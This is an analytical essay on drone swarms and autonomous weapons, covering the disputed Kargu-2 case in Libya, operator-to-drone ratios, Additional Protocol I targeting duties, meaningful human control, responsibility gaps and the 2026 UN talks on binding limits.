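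The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021), the panel's final report to the Security Council. One passage, which ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces, describes an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020 in which drones hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, among the weapons used. It called these weapons autonomous and wrote that they "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

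This is reasonable evidence that forces in Libya had the Kargu-2, but much weaker evidence that the weapon selected a target autonomously there. The panel wrote that conventional armed drones "or" autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 attacked the convoys, along with other loitering munitions, so the sentence doesn't link the Kargu-2 to any particular attack. Soldiers may also not have used the weapon's autonomous functions, since the ICRC case file notes that a person can fly the Kargu-2 manually.

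The panel also didn't establish that the weapon killed anyone. It reported significant casualties among Haftar's forces, but attributed them to the conventional drones and the autonomous weapons together. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) interprets the panel's report as implying that soldiers probably died in the autonomous attack, but acknowledges that this isn't clear. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know which weapon hit which vehicle, what mode the weapon was in, and whether anybody had picked that vehicle beforehand. The wreckage alone probably wouldn't show whether anybody had picked it. The maker later said that operators controlled the strikes, but that doesn't settle the matter either.

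### Lost contact, distance and large salvos

If distance were what removed the power to abort, the cases would line up by distance, and they don't:

| Case | Distance from operator or launch site to target | Last moment to abort |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Up to about 10 km | When jamming cuts the link, seconds before impact |
| Geran-2 with camera and mesh radio | Up to about 150 km | Close to impact, if the network holds |
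| Shahed-136 sent to coordinates | Up to 2,000 km | Launch |
| Bomber-base raid | Up to 4,300 km | Close to impact, unless the signal failed |

Lost contact does more than distance to remove a pilot's power to abort a strike. A pilot in Ukraine could apparently steer a drone at a base 4,300 km away, while one 10 km from a Russian trench could lose contact with the drone just before it struck. Distance still matters because it makes contact harder to keep. A Geran 140 km inside Ukraine needs other drones to relay its signal, and the raid's pilots needed some network that reached across Russia. The cheapest long-range drones have no contact with an operator because their designers gave it up for range.

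Large salvos make it harder to give each long-range drone an operator. In July 2025, Russia launched 728 Shaheds and decoys in one attack. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* says such numbers saturate the defences and raise the hit rate. Attackers therefore have a reason to make their drones arrive together. Lasar's Group, by contrast, can give one pilot five bombers because the bombers arrive one after another. If 100 drones with cameras reached their targets within ten minutes and each needed four minutes of a pilot's time, the attack would take 40 pilots.

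An army with too few pilots to control every drone will probably watch a few and send the rest to coordinates. In September 2026, Janes cited a report by the Russian state news agency Tass in which an unnamed Russian security source said that most drones in Ukraine's long-range attacks follow programmed routes, while people actively control some of those sent after valuable targets. The source has no obvious reason to flatter Ukraine, but no one has confirmed the account. If the account is right, armies give human attention to the targets they most want to hit, which aren't necessarily the ones with the most civilians nearby.

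Salvos also make it harder for defenders to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In the first week of Iran's attacks, Kuwaiti air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down. CSIS connects the mistake to the crowded sky. False targets on crowded screens similarly contributed to the Patriot friendly-fire shootings of 2003.

A network could at least let a commander stop a whole salvo, since one recall order could in principle reach every connected drone without a separate pilot for each. RISE's emergency channel could similarly land all its aircraft. This would help if a ceasefire began while hundreds of drones were in the air.

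## What the law of armed conflict asks of the person who launches a group of drones

A commander who can recall a whole salvo has to know when the law requires a recall. Most of the relevant rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or Iran. The ICRC says customary law, meaning practice that states regard as binding, contains parallel rules that apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

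The protocol's duties apply to an "attack". If a commander launches 20 drones together, it isn't clear whether that is one attack or 20, or how many separate judgements the commander must make.

### One attack or twenty

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Both a single rifle shot and a raid by a hundred bombers fit that definition. The launch of a whole group of drones is one attack on a broad reading, while each drone's strike is an attack on a narrow reading.

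The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) counts seven duties in Article 57, starting with constant care to spare civilians. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. The plural suggests that one attack can have several objectives and that planners have to verify all of them, even if a sortie against twenty targets counts as a single attack.

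How lawyers count attacks matters more for proportionality. Suppose nineteen lorries stand in empty fields and one stands beside a school, where a strike would probably kill ten children. Ten deaths would almost certainly be excessive for destroying one lorry, but might look acceptable if weighed against destroying all twenty. When Britain and several other NATO members joined the protocol, they declared that they would weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. That makes sense for a diversionary raid, whose value lies elsewhere, but is much less convincing here because the commander could leave out the lorry by the school and still destroy the other nineteen. Article 57 separately requires feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, so the commander should probably leave that lorry out either way.

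Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives as one if they lie in a town, a village or a similar concentration of civilians. Its drafters were thinking of bombs that destroy everything between two factories. Suppose a commander approves strikes on "all military lorries in the village", and drones with small warheads then hit three lorries one by one. Nobody has considered the three separately, but the article probably doesn't prohibit the strikes, because it concerns an attack's effects on the ground. It does show that states wanted attackers to treat targets separately where civilians live close together.

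### Twenty drones over 100 square kilometres

Suppose a commander sends 20 one-way attack drones to strike military lorries for one hour in a 10 km by 10 km area containing farmland, two roads and a village. One operator supervises the group over working links.

If the operator has to approve every target and each drone finds one lorry, 20 requests arrive in the hour. If the operator is to be busy no more than 70% of the time, that leaves just over two minutes for each request. If the software also flags two harmless vehicles for every lorry, there are 60 requests and 42 seconds for each. Requests would still queue if the drones found a convoy, because many would arrive at once.

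Whether 42 seconds satisfies Article 57 depends on the word "feasible", which several states have explained as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Article 57 also covers the choice of means and methods of attack, so although no article mentions operators or ratios, planners have to take care in deciding how many drones to give each operator. Here one person had 20 drones, and a second operator would have doubled the time. An army short of operators could argue that 42 seconds was all it could manage, but that argument is weak if the army created the shortage without good reason.

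Under mission-level authorisation, the commander approves the square, the hour and the class "military lorries", and the drones strike whatever matches. The commander therefore has to verify the targets in advance, which means knowing how often the software is wrong and what else is on the roads. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the software recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. With 30 military lorries and 300 civilian vehicles in the square, it flags about 28 lorries and 6 civilian vehicles. Twenty strikes spread at random over the flagged vehicles would hit three or four civilian ones on average. With only 30 civilian vehicles in the square, they would hit fewer than one. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a commander who knows only its accuracy doesn't know enough to launch.

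| Duty | Each target approved | Mission authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the targets | The operator checks each vehicle, in 42 seconds or more | The commander checks the class of target, the traffic and the error rate before launch |
| Weigh civilian harm | The operator looks at what is around this lorry | The commander has to allow for any place where a lorry might stand |
| Cancel or suspend | The operator can refuse one target or stop one drone | Somebody has to be watching and have a link |

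Military lawyers also disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold that is "certain enough", partly because it doesn't reflect how armed forces choose targets. Software that strikes whenever its confidence passes 90% applies such a threshold. It would treat a lorry in an empty field and a lorry outside a clinic the same way unless its designers had programmed a difference.

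Forty minutes into the mission, buses carrying evacuees enter the square. Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that civilian harm would be excessive. An operator watching the video may see the buses and recall the drones. If nobody is watching, the danger never becomes apparent to anyone who could act. Britain has declared that this duty binds only those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. Read alone, the declaration would seem to free an army from the duty if it sends drones that nobody can recall. The duty to choose weapons carefully partly prevents this, because a commander who could have used drones with a working link needs a good reason for using drones without one.

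### Whether a limited mission is judgement enough

Lawyers who want a person to approve each target can cite Article 52, under which an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An army lorry that carried shells at nine o'clock may be carrying wounded soldiers forty minutes later, or its crew may be trying to surrender. A person who approves a class of targets at nine can't know whether either will happen. SIPRI (2020), in a joint project with the ICRC, similarly described the human role as taking part in decisions to use force "in specific attacks".

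Armies could also stretch the meaning of "attack". If an hour of drone operations over 100 km² counts as one attack, nothing in Article 49 prevents an army from counting a week of operations over a whole province as one attack. A single human decision would then cover thousands of strikes. Requiring a person to judge each target prevents this, and inspectors could check compliance against records of who approved each target.

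The opposing case is that the law has never required anyone to see the target. Gunners fire at map coordinates, and warships have long carried missiles that find a ship with their own radar. Article 57 places its duties on those who "plan or decide" upon an attack, and planners work before the attack. Some military lawyers go further and argue that the article requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it.

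An operator's approval can also add very little human judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote American diplomats who told UN talks that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The diplomats added that automation can itself put human judgement into effect. Firlej and Taeihagh call an operator's power to override the machine direct control. Indirect control is the trust people can place in the machine's performance, for example after testing it. A commander who has spent an hour studying one square with a lawyer may well judge better than an operator with 42 seconds. Larger numbers of drones also push armies away from approving each strike. CNAS (2015), an American defence think tank, expected control to shift to the swarm as a whole as the number of machines grew.

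Supporters of mission-level authorisation are right that planning can count as judgement, but it is enough only if the limits are so tight that the same judgement holds for every object the drones could strike. Open farmland that civilians have left might meet that standard if it is watched from the air for the whole hour. A square containing a village and 300 civilian vehicles would not, unless the commander excluded the village and the roads or used a target profile much narrower than "military lorries".

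### Artillery and mines as comparisons

A commander ordering artillery fire may judge a place instead of each object in it, but the place is usually small and the judgement recent. If a battery shells a patch 200 metres on a side, the commander has to know what is in 0.04 km² for the minute or so that the shells are in the air. The drones' square is 2,500 times larger, and they stay for an hour. However, drones strike only what matches the profile, while shells hit whatever is in the patch. The comparison with artillery therefore supports mission-level authorisation for small areas and short times, and gets weaker as the area or time grows.

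Mines are a closer match. A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine chooses the place and, roughly, the class of target, but not the particular vehicle that sets it off. If that is lawful, it seems inconsistent to require a person to approve each drone strike. But a mine stays where soldiers put it, so they can fence it off and put up signs to warn civilians, which they can't do in the same way for a drone's search area.

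States also thought mines needed more than the general rules. A 1996 protocol requires armies to record where they lay mines and to take feasible precautions for civilians, and a 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines for its members, although several of Russia's neighbours have since left it. Anyone who cites mines to defend mission-level authorisation is therefore relying on a weapon that needed its own treaties. Drones have the advantage of being dangerous for an hour instead of decades if they leave no explosives behind, but Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, warns that drones shot down during a swarm attack could leave unexploded warheads for civilians to find.

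Verbruggen, a researcher on military innovation, argues that a swarm should count as a platform, or a system of platforms, rather than a munition, because far more can happen after launch and because its members also react to each other. She concludes that some control after launch is necessary. This is a recommendation to European diplomats, not a rule that courts apply. Her argument applies in full to drones that share out targets among themselves in flight, because a planner can't fix each drone's path in advance. It is weaker for 20 drones that each search their own 5 km² and never communicate, since they resemble 20 separate munitions.

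She also expects legal checks during a mission to be harder with a swarm. The crew of an ordinary drone can look again just before the strike, but swarm operators may be unable to do so because of delayed signals, limited bandwidth and cheap sensors.

### Tracking and tracing

A commander could comply with every article and still have very little control, for example if harmless vehicles stayed away by chance. The most widely used philosophical account of control, proposed by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, sets two conditions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, explains both.

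Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. One way to test this is to ask whether the drone would have turned away if the lorry had been an ambulance, and whether the drones would have stopped if the commander had learned of a ceasefire.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have and their own part in those effects. Longo allows an institution to fill this role.

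Adding drones to a group doesn't strain tracking in the way it strains an operator's attention, because each of twenty copies of good software can tell a lorry from an ambulance as well as a single copy can. But the copies all share the same faults. If the software mistakes one model of farm lorry for a military one, every drone will make that mistake, whereas twenty pilots would probably make different ones. Range mostly affects the part of tracking that depends on the commander. A drone can use its sensors to respond to facts 1,000 km from home, but once it loses its link, it can't respond to anything its commander has learned since launch.

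The commander of the 20 drones can meet the tracing condition by understanding the error rate and the traffic. Adding more copies of the same drone gives the commander little more to understand, but a longer flight adds more because the commander has to know what the area will be like when the drones arrive. If a swarm's behaviour emerges from interactions between its members, perhaps nobody can meet the condition, including the engineers.

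The account explains why a sleepy operator with a veto may have less control than a careful planner without one. Its weakness is that the "at least one" person it requires could be an engineer who has never heard of the mission, and most people would hesitate to say that this engineer controlled the strike. The two conditions also don't specify how much understanding is enough, so an army and its critics could both claim that the same 20-drone mission supports their case.

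### How orders reach a swarm

Verbruggen's analysis shows where tracking could fail. Some swarms have a leader or several layers of command. In others, the drones vote, bid for tasks or react to their neighbours. Swarms with a leader are easier to predict but fail if they lose it. Armies want leaderless swarms because they cope better with jamming, and having no leader can also help a swarm work at long range. But these swarms are harder to predict, which can make them harder to control.

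An operator can steer a swarm through a leader or a "predator", switch it between preset behaviours, change settings such as the distance between drones, or place virtual beacons that attract or repel them. Most of these methods work indirectly, so the operator has to predict how the whole swarm will react. This gets harder as the swarm grows, because the number of possible interactions rises very steeply.

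Verbruggen expects ready-made behaviours, which she calls "playbooks", to be the most common method, and points out that they reflect the intentions of designers rather than operators. She draws a similar contrast between Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Patriot crews only choose between modes that the designers programmed, whereas Aegis commanders write specific instructions for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before Aegis can fire. In the terms of the philosophical account, Aegis lets the commander's reasons shape what the weapon does.

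Her paper described operational military swarms as a few decades away, but Ukrainian units were using small ones within about five years. Those groups usually have three drones and an operator who can abort, so they provide little evidence about the large, leaderless swarms that worried her most.

### Conditions for a supervisor

In more recent work on the supervisor's role, Longo argues that having a person in the loop isn't enough and cites four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two overlap with the power to intervene and the information that most definitions of meaningful control already include. Self-control and intentions are useful additions, because an operator with full information and control may still be exhausted or care only about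 keeping up with the queue.

In the 20-drone case, a larger group can reduce the operator's knowledge and self-control, and longer range can reduce the operator's knowledge and power if the link is poor. Neither necessarily changes the operator's intentions, but an army that judges operators by targets hit per hour may change them, even if each operator controls only one drone.

Longo also draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares responsible action to taking part in traffic. Drivers don't deliberate over every movement, but they are still responsible because they can generally recognise reasons, respond to them and learn from praise, blame and correction. A skilled operator could therefore be responsible for quick decisions too. But drivers find out when they have hit something, while a drone operator may never learn that the "soldiers" were farmers. Without that feedback, the comparison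 gives little support to the claim that someone who approves a target every 42 seconds is responsible for those decisions.

### Who answers for the wrong target

If one drone in the group destroys a bus that its software has classed as a military lorry, the state whose forces launched it is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, regardless of which drone, officer or line of code was at fault, and may have to pay compensation.

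Punishing a person is harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers attacks on civilians only if somebody directed them intentionally. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, but not ordinary carelessness. An operator who mistook the bus for a lorry has probably committed no war crime. Commanders can be guilty of crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but this rule doesn't apply if no subordinate committed a crime, and a drone isn't a subordinate. A case against the commander would have to rest on the decision to launch. Someone who knew that about one in six flagged vehicles was civilian and launched anyway would be in a much worse legal position than someone who had good reason to think the road was empty.

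Philosophers call the remaining problem a responsibility gap. Longo reports four versions from work by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, and the bus could involve all of them:

- Nobody deserves blame for the deaths.
- Nobody involved can explain why the drone chose the bus.
- The public gets no explanation from the army.
- Nobody beforehand was aware or motivated enough to prevent the mistake.

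Logs of each drone's decisions, which Verbruggen mentions as a possible safeguard, could help with the explanations. They help much less with prevention, which matters most to the passengers.

In practice, the nearest person may get the blame anyway. Longo uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure that the wider system produced. The US Navy's first response to the *John S. McCain* collision fits this description. Verbruggen agrees that humans must remain accountable, but asks whether it is just to place that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the weapon. She also worries that using many systems at once could weaken people's sense of responsibility.

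A fairer rule would hold each person responsible for their own decisions. The operator would answer for approving a target that a careful person would have rejected in the time available. Whoever assigned 20 drones to one operator would answer for how little time the operator had, and whoever certified the software would answer for the error rate reported to the commander. This would leave fewer gaps in responsibility, but only if armies record who set the ratio of drones to operators and why.

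### Fewer people who can refuse

These arguments all concern mistakes, but another objection to one person commanding many weapons would apply even if the software never made any. Soldiers can refuse an order to massacre civilians. If one person can give that order to thousands of drones instead, carrying it out may not require anyone else's cooperation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument during a contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show. The next day, hours after the defence secretary declared his company a supply chain risk, he gave an interview to CBS News (*Read the full transcript of our interview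 with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he imagines 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group, and asks "who is holding the button and who can say no". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he raised the same worry about too few "fingers on the button" in an earlier essay. Amodei had a commercial interest in defending his company's contract terms, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

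If each soldier has a 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 64% with 20 pilots flying one drone each, but 5% with one operator for all 20 drones. On average, one drone in 20 stays on the ground in both cases, because a lone operator who refuses grounds all of them. But with 20 pilots, somebody will probably object and may alert other people, while a lone operator will usually carry out the order without objection. Real soldiers influence each other, so the true figures could be far from these.

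One reply is that soldiers aren't a dependable safeguard. Human armies have carried out many massacres, and fear or revenge can make troops crueller than their orders. Drones wouldn't panic, and designers could program them never to strike hospitals. That is an advantage over an angry platoon, but it offers little protection against a leader who can make the programmers remove the restriction.

Another reply is that the operator isn't the only person involved. The RISE trial, for example, involved about a dozen people. According to the newsletter Nonzero, a Pentagon official said existing regulations already forbid removing human judgement entirely from decisions to kill. But one person's judgement might satisfy such a rule. Ground crews can refuse to launch only if they know what the drones are going to attack, and with mission-level authorisation they may know only that a group is flying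 to a certain area.

Amodei accepts the strongest objection, that democracies may need such a fleet because their adversaries will have one. He asks for a discussion of accountability first, not a permanent ban. His example is also very far from current practice. No reported operator in combat has directed more than eight armed drones, and those operators worked in units with many other people. At that scale, drones replace few of the people who could refuse an order. For much larger groups of drones, an army could restore some of this check without hiring more pilots by requiring two people from separate chains of command to approve each launch and telling both what the drones will be allowed to strike.

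## What governments and campaigners propose as limits

Official proposals rarely set a required number of people, such as two to approve each launch. They restrict where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate, and sometimes how many strikes it may make, but they describe the human role in words such as "appropriate" and "effective".

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC published its position in May 2021 and has since repeated it almost unchanged. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that attack people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits:

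- on types of target, for example only objects that are "military objectives by nature"
- on duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- on situations, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and machines work together, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

Several of these limits address problems created by range and numbers. A limit on duration keeps a weapon from acting on a judgement that people made many hours earlier, and a limit on area keeps the ground small enough for planners to know it. The ICRC doesn't define "scale" as a number of drones or of strikes, so that limit is less clear. But the stated purpose is to enable human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack", so a swarm might, for example, have to stop after three strikes until a person authorised more.

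The requirement that an operator be able to intervene addresses the loss of the communication link to the weapon. Interpreted strictly, it rules out any autonomous weapon that flies beyond its operator's communication range. A 2019 working paper from talks at the UN calls supervision, intervention and deactivation "absolute minimum requirements", but adds that even these are not a complete solution.

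The limit on targets depends on what a sensor can recognise. A tank or an air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, but a farm lorry carrying shells becomes one only through its use, which a camera often can't show. Together, the limits would forbid the mission in the earlier example, where 20 drones hunt lorries around a village. They might allow the same mission over empty farmland if somebody could recall the drones.

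However, the limits apply only to autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them. That definition excludes a Shahed flying to fixed coordinates and a group of 20 drones whose operator approves each target within a few seconds. An army could therefore follow all of the ICRC's proposed rules and still overload its operators.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand. A commander who authorises a whole mission could therefore satisfy the requirement.

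The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must stop or obtain further instructions. A drone out of range of its link can't obtain instructions, so it would have to stop, which is a useful safeguard. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a nine-hour search of 10,000 km², a weapon that stays within those limits complies.

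The definitions matter more for the operator ratio. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so one approval can cover several targets. This is reasonable when the group is a convoy visible on a screen, but much less so when it is "the vehicles in that valley". Only the word "specific" in the definition distinguishes the two cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised and other types, and recommends tighter definitions.

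CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with drone groups such as Swarmer's, in which one drone finds the target and others bomb it. A rule applied to each drone separately could fail to account for the group doing both.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. No revised version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still the best guide to American policy.

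A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision of the directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. It would not require notification about weapons that comply with a weaker directive.

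Staffing decisions may affect human control as much as the new wording. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the services were due to receive instructions on careers in robotics by 4 December. Those careers will help determine how many trained operators the services have. The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build affordable uncrewed weapons at scale and win "the cost exchange", so it has a reason to use as few people per drone as it can.

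### Russia, China, Israel, Britain and Ukraine

Russia argued against new restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that international law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Other states would then have no agreed standard for objecting to any ratio of drones to operators that Russia chose.

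China told the same meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies by consensus. In earlier papers, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, can't be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, one with a working off switch wouldn't be banned even if nobody approved its targets.

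British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or settings that people choose before the mission, so Britain could accept mission-level authorisation. Israel has long argued that existing law is enough. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a plan for binding rules in November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

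Ukraine's position is less clear. The article *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or would accept one. President Zelensky called for global rules on AI in weapons at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Yet Ukraine has been testing drones that find and strike ground targets by themselves.

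These policies can be consistent, because a country at war may want a rule that binds its enemy and still refuse to give up a weapon first. If Ukraine joined a treaty and Russia did not, the treaty would restrain Ukraine but not Russia, which gives Ukraine a strong reason to make its acceptance conditional on Russia's.

### The UN talks and the 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate. By 2023, the convention's group of governmental experts had agreed on a report that included limits on targets, duration and scope.

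The group then drafted elements of a possible agreement. The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added a limit on the number of engagements. This is the closest any of these policy texts comes to a limit on swarms, though it limits strikes rather than the number of drones in the air. The draft also described a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. A scout and two bombers could count as a single weapon under that wording, much as CSIS proposes for the kill chain.

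The December draft was provisional and is an unreliable guide to what the group finally agreed about numbers. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the final report requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

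In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. States also disagree about what they accepted. According to the UN transcript of the closing session, Türkiye maintained that the term "control" sets no new legal standard and that control doesn't have to be constant. On that interpretation, a drone could fly beyond the range of its communications link and still be under control.

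The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. Russia obstructed the talks most openly. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of its procedural objections, according to diplomats in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

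Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed on a weaker plan, in which the expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

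Both reactions are reasonable. The group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so developing one is progress. But the members may end up in 2028 with voluntary guidelines, or with nothing if one of them objects.

The General Assembly can act by majority vote. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and a third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in December 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions show how widespread support is, but they are not binding.

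According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines took this route so that Russia and the United States could not veto the treaty, but neither country joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set a standard for its members while leaving out several of the states that make the most advanced of these weapons.

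### Measures that someone could check

None of these policy texts sets a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for each decision. Research on operators suggests such limits, while the ICRC's position and the American directive contain the beginnings of several others:

| Measure | What it would prevent | How a state could check it | Military objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on drones per operator | One person having more drones than they can follow | Count operators and control stations, and inspect software settings | An army short of operators could launch fewer drones than its enemy |
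| Minimum time per decision | Approval by reflex | Examine the times of requests and approvals | Targets may escape or shoot first |
| Automatic abort when the link fails | Strikes that nobody can call off | Jam sample drones on a test range | The enemy could stop every attack by jamming |
| Area and time limits | Strikes outside the place and period that people assessed | Compare mission files with the places and times of strikes | Mobile targets may leave the area |
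| Ban on attacking people by sensor | Software choosing which people to attack | Test whether the drone attacks dummies | Drones could not stop an infantry assault under jamming |
| Logged approvals | Undetected careless approval | Audit the records | Records could expose tactics or soldiers to the enemy |

A state can apply all of these checks to its own forces. Checking another state's forces is much harder, because an army can change its software or staffing in an afternoon, and satellite images would not show either change.

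A cap on the number of drones per operator is simple, but it doesn't limit how quickly the operator must make decisions. If four drones over a busy road each flag one vehicle a minute, their operator has at most 15 seconds per vehicle. If twenty drones over a desert each flag one vehicle an hour, the operator has three minutes. A cap of four would allow the first arrangement and forbid the second. It would be better to limit how many approval requests one person may receive in an hour, and have the drones circle or return when the operator reaches that limit. The rule would also have to define "operator" so that an army could not count its mechanics as operators.

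Software could enforce a minimum decision time by blocking the approval button for a set period, such as 30 seconds. The timers would have to run one after another, or an operator could open ten requests and approve them all half a minute later. If 20 drones flagged 20 vehicles at once, the operator would reach the last decision after ten minutes, using information that could be badly out of date. Armies would probably demand an exception for urgent cases, which would cover most decisions in combat.

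An operator can also wait out a fixed minimum delay without looking at the picture, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone considered the target. No experiment has established how many seconds are enough to judge a real target, and the right number would differ between a tank in a field and a van in a town. A fixed minimum is therefore most useful as a safeguard against the very fastest approvals.

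Automatic abort could mean two different rules. The strict version would require a drone that loses its link to break off every attack. Ukraine could hardly accept that, since its crews already lose many sorties to jamming. A looser version would let the drone finish an attack on a target that a person had already approved, but forbid it to choose another. The 2012 version of the American directive had a rule like this for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, so an army can evidently operate under such a rule.

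The looser rule would still allow some strikes that nobody could stop, as terminal guidance already does. A time limit would reduce the danger, for example by making the drone break off its attack 20 seconds after losing contact. Designers would also need to decide where the drone goes next, because it would still be armed and could come down in a town.

Area and time limits work without a communications link, and strikes leave evidence of where they happened. An investigator who finds a crater 3 km outside the permitted area knows that something went wrong, even if the drone's software is gone, but still has to prove what the permitted area was. To help with this, an army could give a third party a short code computed from the mission file before launch. The code would not reveal the plan, so the army would still have to hand over the file, but investigators could then use the code to check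 whether anyone had altered it.

A ban on attacking people would remove some of the hardest judgements from software, such as whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also fears these weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. A ban could make such weapons harder to buy ready-made, but groups that already adapt hobby drones might write the software themselves.

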